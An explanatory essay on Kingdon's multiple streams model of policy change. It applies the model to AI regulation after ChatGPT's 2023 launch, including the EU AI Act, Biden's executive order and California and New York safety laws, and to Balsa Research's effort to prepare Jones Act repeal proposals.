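# Kingdon's multiple streams model and policy windows in AI governance

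## How Kingdon's model explains policy change

The multiple streams framework is a theory of how governments change policy, which the American political scientist John Kingdon set out in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently, each at its own pace. A major policy change becomes likely only when someone joins the three during a short opening, which he called a policy window. Scholars have since applied the framework to subjects from health care to sport, and people who work on AI policy have adopted its vocabulary.

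Kingdon wanted to explain why an idea's time comes. According to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), he found the phrase "an idea whose time has come" misleading because it suggests an unstoppable movement and hides the conditions that must hold before policy will change. A proposal's merits alone cannot explain why it might sit unread for fifteen years and then become law in two.

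Kingdon studied federal health and transportation policy in Washington, using interviews and 23 case studies. He conducted 247 interviews in four rounds between 1976 and 1979 with congressional staff, civil servants, political appointees, lobbyists, researchers and others close to policy. Mucciaroni describes the interviews as panel interviews in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. Because Kingdon returned each year, he could watch issues gain and lose attention and did not have to rely on people's memories.

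Kingdon defined the agenda as the list of subjects to which officials are paying serious attention at a given time. He distinguished this full list, the governmental agenda, from the decision agenda, the much shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. A subject can stay on the governmental agenda for years, with hearings, speeches and expert panels, and never reach the decision agenda. Kingdon held that a pressing problem or a change in politics can be enough to win attention, but a subject seldom comes up for decision unless somebody has also attached a workable proposal to it.

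### Solutions that exist before their problems

Kingdon's model is an alternative to the textbook account of policymaking, in which officials identify a problem, staff draw up the options, and officials pick the best one. It came from a 1972 paper by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen on how universities and similar organisations make decisions. They described an organisation as, among other things, a collection of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". An occasion for choice, such as a budget meeting, is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and pet solutions they have. The decision depends a good deal on which problems and solutions are present at the time.

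*Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, a 2024 guide to the framework by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, lists six features of such organisations: ambiguity, lack of time, "problematic preferences" (people do not know in advance what they want), "unclear technology" (nobody understands the whole process), "fluid participation" (people drift in and out) and the independence of the streams. The 1972 model had four streams: problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice. Kingdon reduced them to three, replacing participants and occasions with politics.

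Ambiguity differs from uncertainty, which is a lack of information. Ambiguity means that people can reasonably think about the same facts in several ways, so more information does not resolve it. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide?*, give the example of COVID-19, which could be treated as a matter of public health, civil rights, economic policy or globalisation. Better infection figures would not have settled which of these a government was mainly dealing with, so somebody had to persuade it.

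Unclear preferences matter so much to the theory because, if ministers and legislators work out what they want as they go along, someone with a ready proposal and a persuasive description of the problem can influence what they end up wanting. Herweg and colleagues point out, however, that politicians with vague views on policy may still have a very clear wish to stay in power. They also do not assume that the people who promote proposals are especially rational, since these people may have stumbled on an idea and taken it up to advance their careers.

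### The three streams

The problem stream contains conditions that people try to get policymakers to treat as problems. A condition is a fact about the world, such as the rate of traffic deaths, and it becomes a problem when people come to believe government should act on it. Officials learn of conditions mainly through indicators such as unemployment or crime rates, feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events, which are sudden accidents and crises that draw attention to a subject. Kingdon was more cautious about focusing events than many people who borrow the term. Because officials have a crowded agenda, he thought even a major event might not hold their attention unless it reinforced a worry "already in the back of people's minds".

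In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. Kingdon had in mind researchers, congressional staff, planners, budget officials and analysts who work for interest groups, and he compared their ideas to molecules in a "primeval soup", colliding and recombining. Most ideas disappear. Cairney and Zahariadis give his criteria for the survivors, which one can put as questions:

- Would it work if somebody implemented it?
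- Does it fit the values of the specialists in the field?
- Is the likely cost tolerable?
- Would the public, or the part of the public that matters here, accept it?
- Is there a reasonable chance that elected politicians would be receptive?

Few proposals pass at the first attempt, so advocates spend years on what Kingdon called softening up. They circulate papers, testify at hearings, have lunch with people, and introduce bills that they know will fail. Specialists and politicians get used to an idea that once sounded odd, and the idea itself changes as critics find faults in it, often becoming cheaper and more modest. Softening up takes longer than attention to a crisis lasts, so a proposal first drafted when the crisis arrives will usually be too late.

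The politics stream consists of the public mood as politicians perceive it, the balance of interest groups, elections and the make-up of government. Specialists in the policy stream reach agreement mostly by persuading one another, while politicians bargain, and a group may join a coalition because it got something in return. A change of administration can quickly make a policy possible after years of argument have failed, because it replaces the people who needed convincing.

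### How windows open and close

A policy window opens in either the problem stream or the politics stream. A worsening indicator or a crisis may open a problem window, and a new government or a swing in the public mood may open a political one. Even a brilliant proposal in the policy stream does not open a window by itself. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım (2022), in *Institutions in the politics of policy change*, add that political windows are somewhat predictable, because elections come on known dates, whereas problem windows are not.

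Michael Howlett's 1998 quantitative study of Canadian policy found that routine policy windows, which follow regular events such as elections, were far more common than random ones. The study covers only one country, but it is among the few real tests of the framework. In popular use, "policy window" still mostly refers to the unpredictable kind.

Policy windows do not stay open long. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a short guide for campaigners, lists several reasons, drawn from Kingdon, why they close. People may believe that they have dealt with the problem, or conclude that the effort is going nowhere. The crisis may pass, or a key official may leave. Advocates may also fail to settle on a single proposal, so that no proposal has enough support even though many people want action. Cairney and Zahariadis judge that most windows for major change close before anyone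 has used them.

Policy entrepreneurs join a problem, a proposal and political support into one package, in a process called coupling. They are people or groups who put time, money and reputation into promoting a proposal. Kingdon wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". They may be legislators, officials, lobbyists or academics.

How entrepreneurs couple the streams depends on which stream opened the window. Zahariadis (2003), quoted by Hudson, distinguishes two modes. When a crisis opens the window, the entrepreneur has to show that the proposal addresses it. When a new government opens the window, the entrepreneur starts with a proposal the government already believes in and looks for a problem to justify it.

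Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs to "surfers waiting for the big wave", as Cairney and Jones (2016) recall in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*. Skill determines which of them can use a policy window when it opens, but it does not open the window.

### An example: airline deregulation

Airline deregulation is one of the cases in Kingdon's book. For about four decades the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, decided which airlines could fly which routes between states and what fares they could charge. During the 1960s economists produced a large body of work arguing that this kept fares high and protected inefficient companies. By the early 1970s many specialists agreed that the government should let airlines compete, so the policy stream was ready, but regulation changed very little.

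Inflation in the mid-1970s then made prices a political subject, and critics of the Board had a convenient indicator in the fares of airlines that flew only within California or only within Texas. The Board did not control these airlines, and they charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines did over similar distances. Meanwhile, President Gerald Ford took up regulatory reform as part of his answer to inflation, and Senator Edward Kennedy, with the law professor Stephen Breyer on his staff, held hearings on the Board in 1975. Ford and Kennedy agreed on little else. The proposal's ambiguity helped its advocates, because conservatives could see it as less government and liberals as cheaper tickets for consumers.

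President Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 and appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist who favoured competition, to chair the Board. Kahn began to loosen the rules before Congress had acted, so legislators could watch fares fall while they debated. The unions and most of the large airlines fought the bill at first, but Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. Reformers then used the same argument, and much of the same coalition, to win laws on trucking and railroads in 1980. Kingdon used the term "spillover" for the way success on one subject can open a window on a neighbouring one.

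A slow-moving indicator, a change of president and a proposal more than ten years old were enough to set this off without a disaster. National health insurance, another of Kingdon's cases from the Carter years, had a higher public profile but failed. Carter had promised it in his campaign, but he and Kennedy backed different plans, and supporters never united behind one while the opportunity lasted.

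### What later scholars added

Kingdon's successors have tried to make his descriptive model testable. One addition is the problem broker, political scientist Åsa Knaggård's term for someone who works to get a condition accepted as a public problem. A journalist who exposes unsafe hospitals may be a problem broker without favouring any particular reform, whereas a policy entrepreneur always has a proposal to promote. The same person can play both roles, but separating them helps explain cases in which everyone agrees that there is a problem but no proposal gains support as a result.

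The decision window is a larger change. Kingdon's theory stopped once a proposal reached the decision agenda, but many proposals fail after that point. Herweg and colleagues describe an extension in which reaching the decision agenda opens another window, during which the proposal needs a majority. The central figure in this window is a "political entrepreneur", somebody in an elected leadership position, such as the responsible minister, who assembles the votes through package deals, concessions and some manipulation. In the airline case, advocates had secured a place on the agenda by about 1977, and bargaining over the bill took much of the following year. A proposal can therefore reach the decision agenda and still fail for reasons that have little to do with how seriously anyone takes the problem.

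How hard it is to assemble a majority depends on a country's institutions, which Kingdon mostly took for granted because he studied only one country. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım argue that institutions affect every part of the process, including who gets to define a problem. The executive has the advantage where power is concentrated, but small groups can compete with it where power is divided and many bodies can block a decision. If that is right, it should be fairly easy to raise a subject in a system like that of the United States but hard to pass a law about it.

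Scholars have also proposed testable hypotheses. The central one is that a change in the agenda becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready for coupling, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. Others are narrower. For example, Herweg and colleagues predict that problem brokers in autocracies will be more willing to raise problems that earlier government policy did not cause, because officials who report the government's failures may fear punishment.

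### How well the evidence supports it

The framework is popular. In a 2016 review, Michael Jones and colleagues found 1,933 articles that had cited it since 2000, of which 311 applied it in a meaningful way. DeLeo and colleagues repeated the exercise for 2014 to 2022 and found 3,459 articles, of which 334 applied or tested the framework according to their abstracts. The yearly number of applications rose from 19 to 59 over that period, and the studies covered 66 countries. Health was the most common subject, at 27 per cent.

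These figures measure how often the framework is used, which is weak evidence that it is correct. Roughly nine in ten of the later articles mentioned the framework without applying it. Among the 311 earlier applications, 88 per cent were qualitative, and Cairney and Jones report that only 39 had clearly stated hypotheses. They also looked closely at 41 articles, most of which a leading advocate of the framework had listed as good examples. Three of the 41 tested hypotheses, but they did not examine the same thing or use comparable methods, so their combined results support few conclusions.

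Critics trace this to loose use of the concepts. Cairney and Jones describe a low "barrier to entry", meaning that a researcher can read one book, or a couple of its chapters, and produce a publishable case study. Jones and colleagues found that scholars shared the framework's vocabulary but not its definitions. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) complain that it is not even clear in advance who the actors are. Defenders largely accept this criticism of past work, and DeLeo and colleagues respond with common hypotheses and a manual for measuring each concept. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, sees the looseness as the downside of a strength, because flexible concepts let people apply the framework almost anywhere. Rival theories have similar trouble. In a review of 80 studies that used the advocacy coalition framework, which explains policy through long-lasting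 alliances of people with shared beliefs, 55 per cent did not explicitly test any of its hypotheses. This comparison is a fair defence of the framework's standing among its competitors, though it does not make the older case studies any stronger.

The assumption that the streams are independent is a more serious difficulty, because so much of the theory depends on it. Scott Robinson and Warren Eller surveyed people involved in preventing violence in Texas schools and found the same people taking part in both the problem stream and the policy stream. Kingdon's own account also links the streams. Specialists drop proposals that politicians would not accept, and officials are more likely to keep attending to a problem when they know that a solution exists. Herweg and colleagues reply that independence is a "conceptual device", which lets analysts treat the streams as if they were independent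 and then ask how they came together. That seems reasonable as a way to organise a case study, but it means that no finding about who took part in which stream could count against the assumption. The more modest claim, that proposals mature on a different timetable from public attention, is consistent with the Texas result and is probably the part most worth keeping.

Critics also complain that analysts recognise policy windows only afterwards. Once a law has passed, it is easy to say that a window must have been open, but an observer in 1974 would have struggled to say whether airline deregulation had one. Defenders point to signs that researchers can check beforehand, such as a change of government or a problem that threatens the government's re-election. A change of government is a good test because anyone can date it. A threat to re-election is a much weaker test because it depends on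 what politicians believe, which scholars often infer from what the politicians did later.

The same problem is worse for the claim that most windows close unused. Checking it would require counting the windows that closed without a policy change, and a researcher who starts from a new law and works backwards will not find them. A few studies start elsewhere, including Valéry Ridde's work on Burkina Faso and Sharma's study of India, which both describe streams that failed to join.

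## What ChatGPT opened in 2023, and what became law

Before ChatGPT, US officials wrote a lot about AI but regulated very little of it. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examined how they saw AI by analysing 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed as its key AI strategy papers. Schiff went through about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and people they mentioned, and by how they framed AI.

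He compared three framings: innovation (growth, productivity, adoption), geopolitics (competition with rival states) and ethics (fairness, privacy, rights). Innovation came up in 59 of the 63 documents and ethics in 57, but innovation was the most frequent framing in 40, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in only 4. Ethics tended to appear in mission statements and less in the recommendations. Officials also often treated ethics as a way to get the public to trust AI and therefore use it.

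The problem stream was even thinner. Nearly 96 per cent of the events that officials cited concerned technical advances, industry, the military and similar topics. Officials rarely cited the self-driving car crashes and wrongful arrests then in the news, or the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. They mentioned artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, so rarely that Schiff dropped it from his analysis of problems.

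Schiff's explanations draw partly on Kingdon's criteria for a proposal's survival. Officials could picture technical fixes for privacy or bias, but strict precautionary regulation probably went beyond what they would accept. He thought deeper change might take years of persuasion, new decision-makers or an "unprecedented crisis". Schiff did all the coding himself, which limits the study. Nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, so it is better evidence of what federal agencies took seriously than of what Congress might have passed. It still provides a useful baseline by showing that AI was on the governmental agenda before 2023, mostly as something to promote.

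### Why a product launch was enough

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Thomas Birkland and Megan Warnement define focusing events as sudden, fairly uncommon, usually harmful and confined to a particular place. ChatGPT's release was sudden and fairly uncommon, but it was neither a disaster nor confined to one place. It would count under Schiff's looser definition, which includes technical advances.

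How the launch of ChatGPT drew attention matters more than how we label it. Kingdon had noted that policymakers' own experience can direct them to a problem, and any legislator could try ChatGPT. The user figures served as an indicator, and journalists had concrete embarrassments to report, such as a lawyer citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. People who already worried about AI could now point to a specific product. But the launch did not settle what the problem was. A plane crash points fairly clearly to safety, while the same chatbot could convince one senator that AI was becoming dangerous and another that America had to stay ahead.

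Researchers and company executives did much to define the problem. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy, so in the framework's terms its signatories were acting as problem brokers. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined Swedish newspaper opinion pieces from before and after ChatGPT's launch and reached a similar preliminary finding, that academics were leading the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet.

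Proposals in the American policy stream were much less developed. On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. In September the subcommittee's chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework along those lines, but it was an outline, and most of the law still had to be drafted.

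Politics had become more favourable to action on AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held nine closed-door "Insight Forums" with executives, researchers and advocates between September and December. On 1 and 2 November the British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a joint declaration on AI risks.

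*New Global Governance Window*, an essay that applies Kingdon's model to the "AI moment", describes AI as increasingly prominent on governments' decision agendas by this time. That was true in Brussels. In Congress, AI received plenty of attention, but no comprehensive bill was close to a vote.

### The European Union already had a bill

The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so the EU was already deciding how to regulate AI when ChatGPT appeared. The proposal regulated uses of AI according to their risk, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants but not for spam filters. A general-purpose model, which a company can build into either product, had no clear place in this scheme.

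*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) disputes the popular story that ChatGPT blindsided the negotiators. The Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, and others had pointed out the Act's gap on general-purpose systems in a public consultation in August 2021. Slovenia raised it that November while chairing the Council, which represents member governments, and by late 2022 the governments had agreed that providers of such systems should carry some obligations. Uuk helped shape these provisions and has a reason to stress the groundwork, but the dates support the main point that specialists had identified the gap, and begun to fill it, before the public had heard of ChatGPT.

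ChatGPT's launch made AI regulation urgent and changed what went into the law. Early in 2023, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, described a reported last-minute suggestion in the European Parliament to add to the high-risk list AI-generated text that could pass for human writing. By June, Parliament had adopted separate, tiered rules for foundation models, the large models that companies use to build many applications.

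The bill nearly failed because of this regime. In November France and Germany asked for the regime to be withdrawn, arguing that it would hurt European companies such as the French start-up Mistral, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a negotiating meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he would have put the chances of passage that day at "maybe 0% or 10%". *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory based partly on internal documents, accused large technology companies of using privileged access to weaken the rules.

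Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, inform the developers who build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data, with lighter duties for open-source models. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. The deal was looser than Parliament's June text, and Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

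ChatGPT therefore did little to put AI on the EU's agenda, but it strongly influenced the rules for general-purpose AI models. Some duties for these models would probably have become law anyway, since member governments had already accepted them. The events of 2023 had more influence on the special tier for the most capable models. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

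### An executive order that lasted fifteen months

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. It also gave federal agencies dozens of tasks.

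Of the three outcomes, the order can be traced most clearly to the 2023 opening, but it was also the easiest to undo. A president can issue an order without winning a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way. In July 2024, the Republican Party's platform promised to repeal it. That December, Leicht (2024) warned in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that safety advocates had failed to protect the order from partisan attack. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This fits Kingdon's model, in which a change of government also opens a window for opponents of existing policy.

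Leicht, a policy researcher, thought the window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". Advocates had pressed for binding rules on dangers that had mostly not yet appeared. Such rules had immediate drawbacks but only later benefits, and advocates lost credibility when their alarming forecasts failed to come true. He would have put more effort into government AI safety institutes, which met less resistance and could build expertise for the next window. The Trump administration's decision to keep the US institute partly supports his view, though in June 2025 it removed "safety" from the institute's name and shifted its mission towards standards and competitiveness. Leicht conceded that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous abruptly, without smaller harms to give warning.

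### Why Congress passed no comprehensive law

Schumer's forums led to a "roadmap" in May 2024, which called for $32 billion a year in research spending and left regulation to the committees. Congress went no further before the November election, and as of September 2026 it had still enacted no comprehensive framework for AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The four common explanations apply to different stages.

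The lack of a mature bill best explains why Congress did not regulate AI in 2023. Schiff's documents contain few worked-out regulatory proposals, and Blumenthal and Hawley still had only an outline ten months after ChatGPT's launch. The EU already had a legal text, more than two years old, that it could amend. The explanation is weaker for later years. In July 2024 a Senate committee approved a bipartisan bill to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, but the bill never received a floor vote. By late 2025 California had enacted a short law that Congress could have copied.

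No comprehensive AI bill reached the floor of Congress in 2023 or 2024, so whether one had majority support was never tested. Votes on narrower questions give some indication of what members would support. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, and only two members of the House voted against it. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Members could agree to address a specific harm and to reject a particular ban on state regulation, but neither vote shows a majority for federal rules on the most capable models.

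Industry opposition is harder to assess, partly because it varied with how specific the proposal was. Altman invited regulation in May 2023, when there was no text to object to. In 2024 OpenAI was among the companies that resisted a detailed bill in California (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Companies may well have discouraged members of Congress from drafting anything, though this would leave little public trace. Opposition alone does not explain the outcome, since companies also lobbied hard in Brussels, where they weakened the law but did not stop it.

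Fading attention is the least convincing of the four. Attention to AI's risks declined, and under Trump federal policy returned to something like the emphasis on innovation that Schiff had found. But AI remained a prominent subject, and in 2025 Congress was still fighting over who should regulate it.

AI reached the governmental agenda, but a comprehensive law never reached a decision window. The most likely explanation is that Congress was paying attention in 2023 but had no legislative text, and that nobody assembled a majority for the texts that came later. With only one Congress to examine for each period, nobody can separate the causes with much confidence.

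### California and New York

State legislatures moved faster. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as in Biden's order. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down models under their control, and could have made them liable for catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August.

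Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 1047 is the state bill most clearly tied to the policy window that opened in 2023, and it failed at the last step of the decision stage, after the legislature had passed it.

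According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted experts to advise the state. Their 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a bill that follows this approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

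Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, despite Newsom's complaint about regulating by size. This suggests that SB 1047's liability provisions and mandatory precautions had been a greater obstacle than the threshold.

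New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same threshold. Developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and those with annual revenues above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The law exempts the incident reports from public disclosure. Illinois has since enacted a similar law.

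New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. California's influence on the act shows mainly in later amendments that brought the two laws closer together. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as the inspiration for the New York and Illinois laws, which is only partly right for New York.

The 2023 opening contributed indirectly to both laws. It led to SB 1047, the argument over that bill led to the expert report, and SB 53 followed the report. State law now includes the computing threshold from Biden's order, which is no longer in effect. But the states also acted because the federal government had not, and they continued after Trump told them to stop. Six months later, the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly regulating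 AI. This looks like what Kingdon called spillover, from one level of government to another.

### Europe's 2026 amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act before much of it had taken effect. Parliament approved the amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and they came into force in July. They postpone the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also ban "nudifier" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

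One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. Another reason was a political mood that favoured competitiveness and lighter regulation. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels only bought itself time.

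Little of this goes back to 2023. In Kingdon's terms, the amendments came from feedback on an existing policy and from a change in politics. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were the core of the Commission's 2021 proposal. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose AI, the part of the law that ChatGPT influenced most, began on schedule in August 2026.

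## Preparing proposals before a window opens

In 2023 the EU had a bill to amend and Congress did not. Many advocates have concluded from this that they should write their proposals before anyone asks for them. Attention to a subject usually lasts weeks or months. A usable proposal takes much longer, because somebody has to decide which agency will run it, whom it will cover, what it will cost and how to punish violations, and critics need time to find the mistakes. The advocates argue that legislators under pressure to act will therefore tend to use a text that already exists, which gives whoever wrote it a large influence on the law.

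Language models have weakened one part of the argument for preparing proposals early, since anyone can now use them to produce a passable draft bill in an afternoon. They have done much less to shorten the bargaining and persuasion that make a draft usable. The argument also assumes, more doubtfully, that legislators who want to act and have a draft will also have the votes.

### Friedman's version and Kingdon's

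The economist Milton Friedman put the argument more bluntly in the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*. "Only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change", he wrote, and what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought his job was to keep alternatives available until "the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable".

*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies this to Washington. It says that congressional staff are easy to meet, contrary to what newcomers expect, and often agree with what they hear, but that nothing happens afterward because staff are waiting for a crisis and think that pushing before one is pointless. The essay advises advocates to publish their predictions and proposals in the meantime, and to let weak opportunities pass so that nobody takes them for cranks. When a good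 enough crisis arrives, they can say "Called it" and point to "a binder of policy proposals".

The essay's main examples are the PATRIOT Act, the 2008 bank rescue and the income support of the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the bank rescue became law three weeks after Lehman Brothers failed. These examples show how fast Congress can move, but they give more mixed evidence on preparation. The Justice Department had sought many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers for years. Treasury officials had sketched a plan to buy banks' bad assets five months before Lehman failed. Having that plan got the money approved, but once the rescue was law the Treasury quickly switched to buying shares in the banks.

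A prepared proposal need not fit the crisis closely. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the American drug industry since 1959, and the scandal over thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, gave his bill its chance to pass. The best-known requirement of the resulting 1962 law was that companies prove their drugs work, though the problem with thalidomide was that it was unsafe.

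Kingdon agreed with Friedman that the proposal usually has to come first, but he did not think that only crises open windows. One commenter on the essay asked whether the Trump administration was a counterexample, since it had made many radical changes without an obvious crisis. It is a counterexample to Friedman's sentence, but it fits Kingdon's model, because a change of government also opens a window. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had prepared for that window by publishing a 900-page book of proposals in 2023 for the next Republican president.

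Friedman's phrase about ideas "lying around" also omits most of the work needed to get an idea adopted. In Kingdon's model, an idea will probably go unused unless advocates have already got the policy community used to it, which Kingdon calls "softening up", and a policy entrepreneur is promoting it.

### Balsa Research

Balsa Research, also called Balsa Policy Institute, is a small American organisation that is unusually open about its strategy of preparing proposals in advance. Its founder, Zvi Mowshowitz, is best known for writing about AI, but Balsa works on shipping, housing and environmental review. In *Why Balsa Research is Worthwhile*, Mowshowitz argued that Washington has plenty of think tanks but hardly any do the preparatory work a new law needs. One of his examples was the Republican promise to "repeal and replace" Barack Obama's health care law. The party had no replacement when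 the vote came, despite having had years to prepare one.

Balsa Research's early plan, set out in *A Better Way*, began with commissioning academics to measure what a bad law costs. Balsa thought this was affordable, since one estimate for a comprehensive study was $75,000. It would also collect solutions in a policy binder and have professionals draft legislation that anticipated how Congress would "inevitably make it worse". Then it would lobby members of Congress and support friendly candidates, especially in primaries.

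Balsa has since dropped the second half of this plan. Balsa Research's *Current Thinking Around the Jones Act*, updated in April 2026, says it does not lobby, because shipping politics has resisted direct advocacy for a century and another voice would add little. Balsa now aims to produce documentation neutral enough to give politicians cover for changing their minds. Model legislation comes last, once Balsa is satisfied with its research. It expects an "intense scramble" for proposals when the window opens, and wants those involved to have good information. In Kingdon's terms, Balsa works in the policy stream and leaves others to couple the streams.

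Balsa Research's only full-time employee wrote *Springtime in DC* (2025) after spending part of that spring opposing a separate proposal. The US Trade Representative, the government's trade office, had proposed that American-built ships carry 20 per cent of US exports. Balsa calculated that the existing ships could carry about 2 per cent. Most other objectors were focusing on a proposed port fee, so Balsa used its five minutes at the public hearing to address the export rule. About a month later, the Trade Representative dropped the rule for everything except liquefied natural gas.

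Balsa claims 1 to 3 per cent of the credit, which is believable for one of almost sixty testimonies. However, the conditions were favourable. An agency was already making a decision, had set a deadline and had asked for comments, so Balsa did not need to find a sponsor or a majority.

### The Jones Act waiver as a test

The Jones Act of 1920 is a much harder target. It requires ships that carry goods between American ports to be American-built, American-owned and American-crewed. In *Repeal the Jones Act of 1920*, Mowshowitz argues that it has nearly destroyed the trade it was meant to protect, leaving fewer than 100 oceangoing ships in the fleet. He thinks repeal would bring enough benefits to compensate the shipyards and carriers in full. Critics such as the libertarian Cato Institute had attacked the law for years, but in his view they had not worked backwards from what a successful repeal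 would need.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The war effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil (Lewis 2026, *The Jones Act Waiver of 2026*). On 17 March the Department of Homeland Security waived the Jones Act for a long list of energy and farm products. *Jones Act Waiver Extended Another 90 Days* (Schuler 2026) reports that the administration has extended the waiver three times, most recently until 14 February 2027. The waiver is the longest in the law's history.

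MarineLink's *White House to Extend Jones Act Shipping Waiver* (2026) reports that the government granted about 300 waivers under the blanket rules of March and May, and about 48 more after August, when it narrowed the rules and began to approve voyages case by case. It also reports that some analysts expected the waiver to cut petrol prices by only pennies a gallon. The effect on shipping was easier to see. *Waterborne shipments from the U.S. Gulf Coast increased in April and May* (2026), from the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency, found that shipments of oil and fuel from the Gulf Coast to the West Coast had more than quadrupled from a year earlier.

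Opponents of the Jones Act had a near-ideal opportunity, with a crisis, high fuel prices, and a waiver that showed what happens without the law. Balsa Research published a brief analysis when the administration announced the waiver. It later found that the waiver voyages had not affected the operations of existing Jones Act ships, and released preliminary findings on how much shipping the law had been suppressing. But it had no model bill, and three weeks after the waiver began, it said that draft legislation would follow the research.

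Nine months before the waiver, Senator Mike Lee had already introduced the *Open America's Waters Act* (2025), which would repeal the Jones Act's restrictions. Representative Tom McClintock introduced a companion bill in the House. Hansen (2021), in *Republican Jones Act reform bills introduced*, counted that year's version as the fourth of the same name. Congress has not passed any of them.

The obstacle to repeal was political. On 30 June, 52 House Republicans, including Speaker Mike Johnson, asked Trump to let the waiver expire, according to Argus' *Republicans urge Trump to restore Jones Act* (2026). Trump extended it anyway, which he could do without Congress, but repeal needs a vote in the House, whose leaders had just opposed the waiver. Transport Topics' *Trump's Jones Act waiver sparks long-term policy fight* called repeal's path through Congress "tenuous".

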